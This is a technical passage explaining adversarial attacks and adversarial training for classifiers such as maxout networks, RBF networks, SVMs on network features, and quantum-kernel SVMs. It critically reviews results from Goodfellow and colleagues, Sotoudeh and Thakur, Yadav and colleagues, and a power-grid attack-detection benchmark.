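The maxout network made fewer mistakes than softmax regression, but it was not necessarily more robust, because FGSM is close to the worst-case attack on softmax regression, while a stronger attack could have fooled the network more often. The network was also far more confident in its mistakes.

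The RBF network stands out because its confidence fell sharply when the attack fooled it, from an average of 60.6 percent on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" in this sense, although the network still got more than half of the altered digits wrong.

It would be a mistake to read this as a result about RBF SVMs. The RBF network gives each class a response of the form

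p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)·β(x − μ))

where μ is a centre and β is a matrix that makes the response fall as x moves away from μ. Far from every centre, all the responses are close to zero and the network in effect reports that no class is present. An RBF SVM has no way to report this, because the sign of b still picks a class far from all the support vectors.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the models on 10,000 images of random noise, counting an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network had an error rate of 98.35 percent and softmax regression 59.8 percent, while the RBF network made no errors. An ordinary RBF SVM would have classified every image as a digit. A designer could make it reject inputs that lie far from all its support vectors, so that it behaved more like the RBF network.

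Even for the RBF network, the low confidence depends partly on the attack. Moving the input away from the correct centre raises the loss, but it also leaves the input in a region where all the network's responses are weak. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would move the input toward another class's centre instead, though the reported figures do not show whether ε = 0.25 would get it close enough.

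### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues used these results to argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. One step in a direction computed at the original image usually produced an error, and when they varied ε along the FGSM direction, the maxout network's scores changed in long, nearly straight segments. People had previously suspected that extreme nonlinearity left small pockets of error scattered among the correct answers, but in that case one step should rarely have produced an error.

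Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the errors of different models by testing softmax regression and the RBF network on digits altered to fool the maxout network. On images that both models got wrong, softmax regression predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for the RBF network. They took this as a sign that deep networks learn something close to a linear classifier. The agreement is only modest support for the theory, because some digits look alike, and two models can both misclassify an altered 4 as a 9 without having similar weights.

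Tanay and Griffin had already used half-black, half-white images to show that a linear classifier need not be vulnerable. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption about networks directly. Their algorithm finds every point on the straight line between two inputs where the network passes from one linear patch to another. They applied it to the line from an image to its FGSM version, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

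If the network were linear over this distance, the line would stay inside one patch, but it crossed many. It also tended to cross more patches per unit of distance than a line in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 for normally trained networks in one comparison. The network is thus unusually nonlinear along the FGSM direction.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that this test is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring patches might have almost the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the patches along the line. The average error was more than 250 percent. They conclude that their results "falsify the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

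This conclusion counts against the claim that networks are nearly linear around each image, but it counts less against the weaker claim that they are linear enough for one step to work. An average error combines changes in the gradient's steepness with changes in its direction. If a gradient grew to 3.5 times its original length without turning, the error would be 250 percent, but the sign step would still be optimal. FGSM only requires the loss to be higher at the end of the step than at the start, as it was on most of the networks in the 2014 tests.

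Their comparison of training methods is a bigger problem for the theory. Networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer patches for the same change in input, so they were more linear. If excessive linearity made networks vulnerable, this training should have made them less linear.

A linear SVM can be robust if its margins are large relative to ‖w‖₁. A robust network can likewise have long, straight segments, provided they are not steep. Near-linearity explains why a single step can find an error with little computation, but the steepness of the score relative to the margin determines whether an allowed perturbation can cause an error at all.

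The other half of the theory is that strongly nonlinear models resist attack. Yadav and colleagues varied the smoothness of the kernel in a family that runs from the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − s‖/σ), to the much smoother Gaussian (RBF) kernel. Smoother kernels gave lower accuracy under attack. Shortening the length scale σ, which is equivalent to raising γ in an RBF kernel, gave higher accuracy. Both results fit the idea that nonlinearity protects a model, but they also fit the gradient masking that Han and Rubinstein found at large γ.

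### Adversarial training of a maxout network

For a linear SVM, adversarial training needs only the extra term ε‖w‖₁. A network has no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues generated new FGSM images throughout training, using the network's current weights. The loss weighted the original and altered images equally.

Adversarial training worked well by the standards of 2014. It cut the maxout network's error on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. It also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. With a larger network and a different rule for stopping training, the error averaged 0.782 percent over five runs, compared with 1.14 percent for the larger network without adversarial training. Adding random noise of the same size during training made little difference, with FGSM errors of 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise. However, when the adversarially trained network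 misclassified an altered image, its confidence still averaged 81.4 percent.

Training a network on the FGSM loss differs subtly from training an SVM. Each weight update changes the direction an attacker would choose, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the FGSM loss cannot anticipate this change, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined. For a linear SVM, this makes no difference to the gradient. Differentiating the worst-case hinge loss with respect to w gives −y x + ε sign(w), the same expression as treating the altered input as fixed, because the sign step is the true worst case. On a network the sign step may not be the worst case, and training then protects only against the particular point that FGSM chooses.

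This is one reason an FGSM error of 17.9 percent overstates the network's robustness. The L-infinity region around an image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and FGSM tests only one. Training can raise the margin at that corner, or change the loss near the image so that the gradient points to a corner the network classifies correctly, while errors remain elsewhere in the region. The ReLU example above would have passed an FGSM test at ε = 0.3 in this way.

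In the original experiment, FGSM images made for the ordinary maxout network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6 percent of the time, more often than images made with the trained network's own gradient. The difference was about 170 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, too many to attribute to chance. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should not do worse than one who uses another model, so the result suggests that adversarial training had made the network's own gradient slightly less useful to an attacker, a mild form of gradient masking.

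Ordinary training still produces fragile image classifiers. Yadav and colleagues used PGD to attack WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy was 93.57 percent on the original images and 0.02 percent under attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Adversarial training helps, but it protects only against a limited range of changes. On KMNIST, they trained two smaller networks against changes of 16/255 and tested them at 40/255. The convolutional network classified 28.0 percent of the images correctly, and the fully connected one 20.1 percent.

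### Does resistance require a hidden layer?

Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded from their experiments that only models with a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, should be trained to resist attacks. Their argument relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent any function as accurately as required. In principle, the output of such a network can therefore stay constant around each training example and change only between classes. A linear score can't do this because its slope is the same everywhere.

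A classifier is robust around an example if its margin there is larger than any reduction the attacker can cause, even if its output varies nearby. The ideal linear SVM has such a margin on Tanay and Griffin's images for any ε below 0.5. Adversarial training can also make a linear model somewhat more resistant when the data contain a few strong features.

The claim is more convincing for data that a linear classifier can't separate. Suppose the only feature is 0 in class +1 and either −1 or 1 in class −1. No linear classifier gets all three points right. A nonlinear one with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 does, and it still classifies them correctly after any change smaller than 0.5.

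That nonlinear classifier could be an RBF SVM, because functions built from Gaussian kernels can also approximate any continuous function over a bounded region. An RBF SVM can be described as a network with a hidden unit for each support vector, as Liu and colleagues did for their verifier, although it has no hidden layer in the usual sense. Each unit is centred on a training example, so training can adjust the unit's weight but can't move its centre.

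Kernel models can also learn to resist attacks in practice. Yadav and colleagues' adversarially trained kernel logistic regression classified 88.40 percent of unaltered KMNIST characters correctly and 82.40 percent under PGD at 20/255. As in any empirical test, the second figure is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only a trained hidden layer helps. Resistance depends on whether the model can represent a boundary that leaves enough room around each example.

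### An SVM on a network's features

Some systems use a neural network to convert an image into a list of features and an SVM to classify those features. In 2017, Melis and colleagues attacked one such system, the object recogniser of the iCub humanoid robot.

The attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the chain rule supplies it. If the network turns an input x into features φ(x) and a linear SVM computes g(x) = w·φ(x) + b, then

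∇g(x) = J(x)ᵀw

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel. In practice the attacker never has to build this matrix. She starts backpropagation at the feature layer with w, and the network's layers carry it back to the pixels. For a kernel SVM, she starts with the weighted sum of kernel gradients at φ(x). As with a plain SVM, she should differentiate the score instead of the hinge loss.

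For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the network computes the features max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, 2x₂ − x₁). The SVM has w = (3, −4) and b = 0. The input (0.8, 0.3) has the features (0.5, 0), so its score is 1.5. Only the first feature is nonzero, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3). If the true label is +1 and ε = 0.2, the sign step moves the input to (0.6, 0.5).

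The linear approximation predicts a score of 1.5 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.3, which would leave the class unchanged. The actual features are (0.1, 0.4) and the score is −1.3, because the step activated the second feature, which contributed nothing to the gradient at the starting point. The SVM's score is still linear in the features but not in the pixels, so the single-step attack is no longer exact. A tester therefore cannot use the formula ε‖w‖₁ to prove such a system robust, and should use PGD rather than a single step.

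A large gap in feature space doesn't by itself make the SVM robust, because a small change to the pixels may move the features a long way. One possible fix is to train the SVM against changes of size ε in its features. Goodfellow and colleagues tried something similar with networks, and their best results never involved perturbing the final hidden layer, whose outputs feed a linear classifier. They attribute this to underfitting, since the last layer is linear and has little capacity to learn resistance. They also found that networks with unbounded hidden units responded to perturbations of those units by making their outputs very large, so that a fixed ε became relatively small. An SVM on fixed features can't change their scale, but the same ε can still be a much larger change relative to one network's features than to another's.

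If the features are fragile, the defender has to change the network to make them more stable, because replacing its final layer with an SVM changes only the final decision boundary. The SVMs on hand-designed HOG features had the same limit, and attacks made on a neural network also fooled them.

### SVMs and image networks under the same attack

SVMs and neural networks are hard to compare using most older studies because the data, perturbation limits or attacks differ. Yadav and colleagues ran the same L-infinity attacks on both, using the same images. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and none of these models was adversarially trained.

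| Data and model | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: WideResNet | 93.57 | 13.54 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST: LeNet | 90.54 | 55.67 | 26.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Gaussian SVM | 89.62 | 73.17 | 50.67 | 8.29 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Laplacian SVM | 90.01 | 82.18 | 69.11 | 34.76 | 4.50 |
| KMNIST: WideResNet | 98.61 | 97.60 | 94.99 | 30.65 | 0.05 |
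| KMNIST: LeNet | 95.49 | 92.40 | 87.34 | 57.57 | 4.06 |
| KMNIST: Gaussian SVM | 93.14 | 88.74 | 82.99 | 49.51 | 3.89 |
| KMNIST: Laplacian SVM | 90.54 | 87.34 | 82.89 | 60.43 | 11.37 |

On Fashion-MNIST, both SVMs did much better under attack than the networks. LeNet and the SVMs had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, so initial accuracy does not explain the difference between them. At 8/255, the Laplacian SVM still classified 69 percent of the images correctly, compared with 27 percent for LeNet.

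On KMNIST, by contrast, the Gaussian SVM was less accurate than LeNet at every limit in the table, and the large WideResNet was the most accurate model up to 8/255. Only the Laplacian SVM overtook both networks, at 20/255. Yadav and colleagues write that both kinds of SVM outperform LeNet on problems with several classes, but their figures for the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST do not support this. The paper's text also gives that SVM an accuracy of 16.2 percent at 40/255, which would be well above LeNet's, while the table of PGD results gives 3.89 percent, slightly below LeNet's.

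The input scaling is the same for every model, since all received the same images and the limits are fractions of the same brightness range. The models had similar starting accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, but on KMNIST the WideResNet started 8 points ahead of the Laplacian SVM. Yadav and colleagues tuned the SVMs by searching over kernel widths and regularisation strengths, but trained the convolutional networks with standard settings.

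Attack strength is the weakest part of the comparison. Yadav and colleagues attacked each model with 100 steps of PGD, and their main results use the lower of the accuracies under PGD and AutoPGD. But the same number of steps may not give equally strong attacks on different models. They acknowledge that their attacks were tuned for networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. However, the Laplacian kernel, which did best, has a sharp peak at every support vector, and the gradient can point in the wrong direction even with a smooth RBF kernel.

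Their black-box check does not rule out errors that PGD missed. For most models, it estimated the slope from only 16 random directions, which is very few for an image with 784 pixels. On KMNIST at 40/255, it left the Laplacian SVM with an accuracy of 69.24 percent, while PGD left it with 11.37 percent. An attack this much weaker than PGD could easily miss the same errors.

The check found severe masking in random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel the same way adv-SVM does. One built for the Laplacian kernel kept 84.62 percent accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at 8/255, but only 30.12 percent under the black-box attack. Random-feature versions of the Gaussian kernel did not show this gap, which is mildly reassuring for adv-SVM.

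A fairer comparison of the two kinds of model could add an attack designed for kernel SVMs, such as Han and Rubinstein's gradient quotient, and report the worst result for each image. If the Laplacian SVM still did better on Fashion-MNIST, masking would be a less plausible explanation.

The advantage is also smaller or absent on other data. In a limited test on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 points on four of the pairs, but LeNet was more robust to L-infinity attacks. Yadav and colleagues also tested kernel ridge regression on tabular data, using an attack that satisfies the constraints between features. Kernel ridge regression was more robust than a fully connected network on phishing and bank-marketing data but clearly less robust on census data. These results don't support a general ranking of kernel machines and networks.

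### Quantum-kernel SVMs

A quantum-kernel SVM is an ordinary SVM with an unusual similarity function. A quantum circuit encodes each input x as a quantum state φ(x), and the kernel is the squared overlap of two such states:

k(x, s) = |⟨φ(x)|φ(s)⟩|²

The quantum kernel equals 1 when two states are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. The score is still a weighted sum over support vectors, so the same attack formulas apply. *Quantum Support Vector Regression for Robust Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that adversarial attacks extend easily to quantum models because the optimisation still runs on a classical computer.

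The gradient is harder to obtain on real quantum hardware. A circuit's intermediate values are not available for backpropagation, so the attacker uses the parameter-shift rule, which runs the circuit at two shifted settings to find one derivative. For a quantum kernel, this takes at least two circuits for each pair of feature and support vector. With 784 pixels and 500 support vectors, one gradient would take at least 784,000 circuits, and the attacker has to run each one many times because its output is random. For this reason, *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) describes FGSM as impractical for high-dimensional quantum data. On a simulated circuit, the attacker can differentiate the calculation directly.

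Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, used simulation to compare a quantum-kernel SVM with an RBF SVM, a small neural network and five other kinds of model. The models had to distinguish cyberattacks on a power grid from natural events. They reduced 128 features to 8, gave every model the same 50 tuning trials and limited the L-infinity change to half a standard deviation of each reduced feature.

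Performance was measured with the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and gives both classes equal weight. Without an attack, the quantum-kernel SVM scored 0.56, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing.

Records that PGD had altered to attack the neural network lowered the SVM's score only to 0.52. PGD using the SVM's own kernel gradient lowered it to 0.01.

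The transferred attack removed roughly two-thirds of the SVM's advantage over random guessing, reducing it from about 0.06 to about 0.02. The SVM still looks robust because it kept more than 90 percent of its total score. The direct attack pushed the score far below random guessing by turning nearly every correct answer into a wrong one.

Islam and Shihavuddin also tried an attack that moves inputs away from the support vectors instead of raising the loss. It caused the SVM to give 96 percent of the records the same label. This disables the detector, but its F1 score stays much higher than under the direct attack because that label is still correct for one class.

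The scores of both kernel machines rose again at larger values of ε, so 20 steps of PGD were too few there. Islam and Shihavuddin therefore report results at the most damaging ε within the limit. This partly corrects for the weak attack, but the attacked scores are still upper bounds.

This comparison matches inputs, tuning budgets and limits better than most, and each differentiable model faced an attack on its own gradient. But the models had learned little. Without an attack, the RBF SVM scored 0.578 and the neural network 0.522, so they did not have much accuracy to lose. The data were also easier than they should have been, because 45.8 percent of the test records had a near-copy in the training set. When Islam and Shihavuddin kept whole files out of training, the quantum-kernel SVM scored only 0.508.

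They found no quantum model that was more accurate or consistently more robust than the classical ones on any of their datasets. The limit on the attacker is also somewhat abstract, because a change to 8 reduced features corresponds to linked changes in all 128 original ones, including status flags that can't take fractional values. The gap between 0.52 and 0.01 is still a clear reason not to judge a kernel SVM by attacks made for a neural network.
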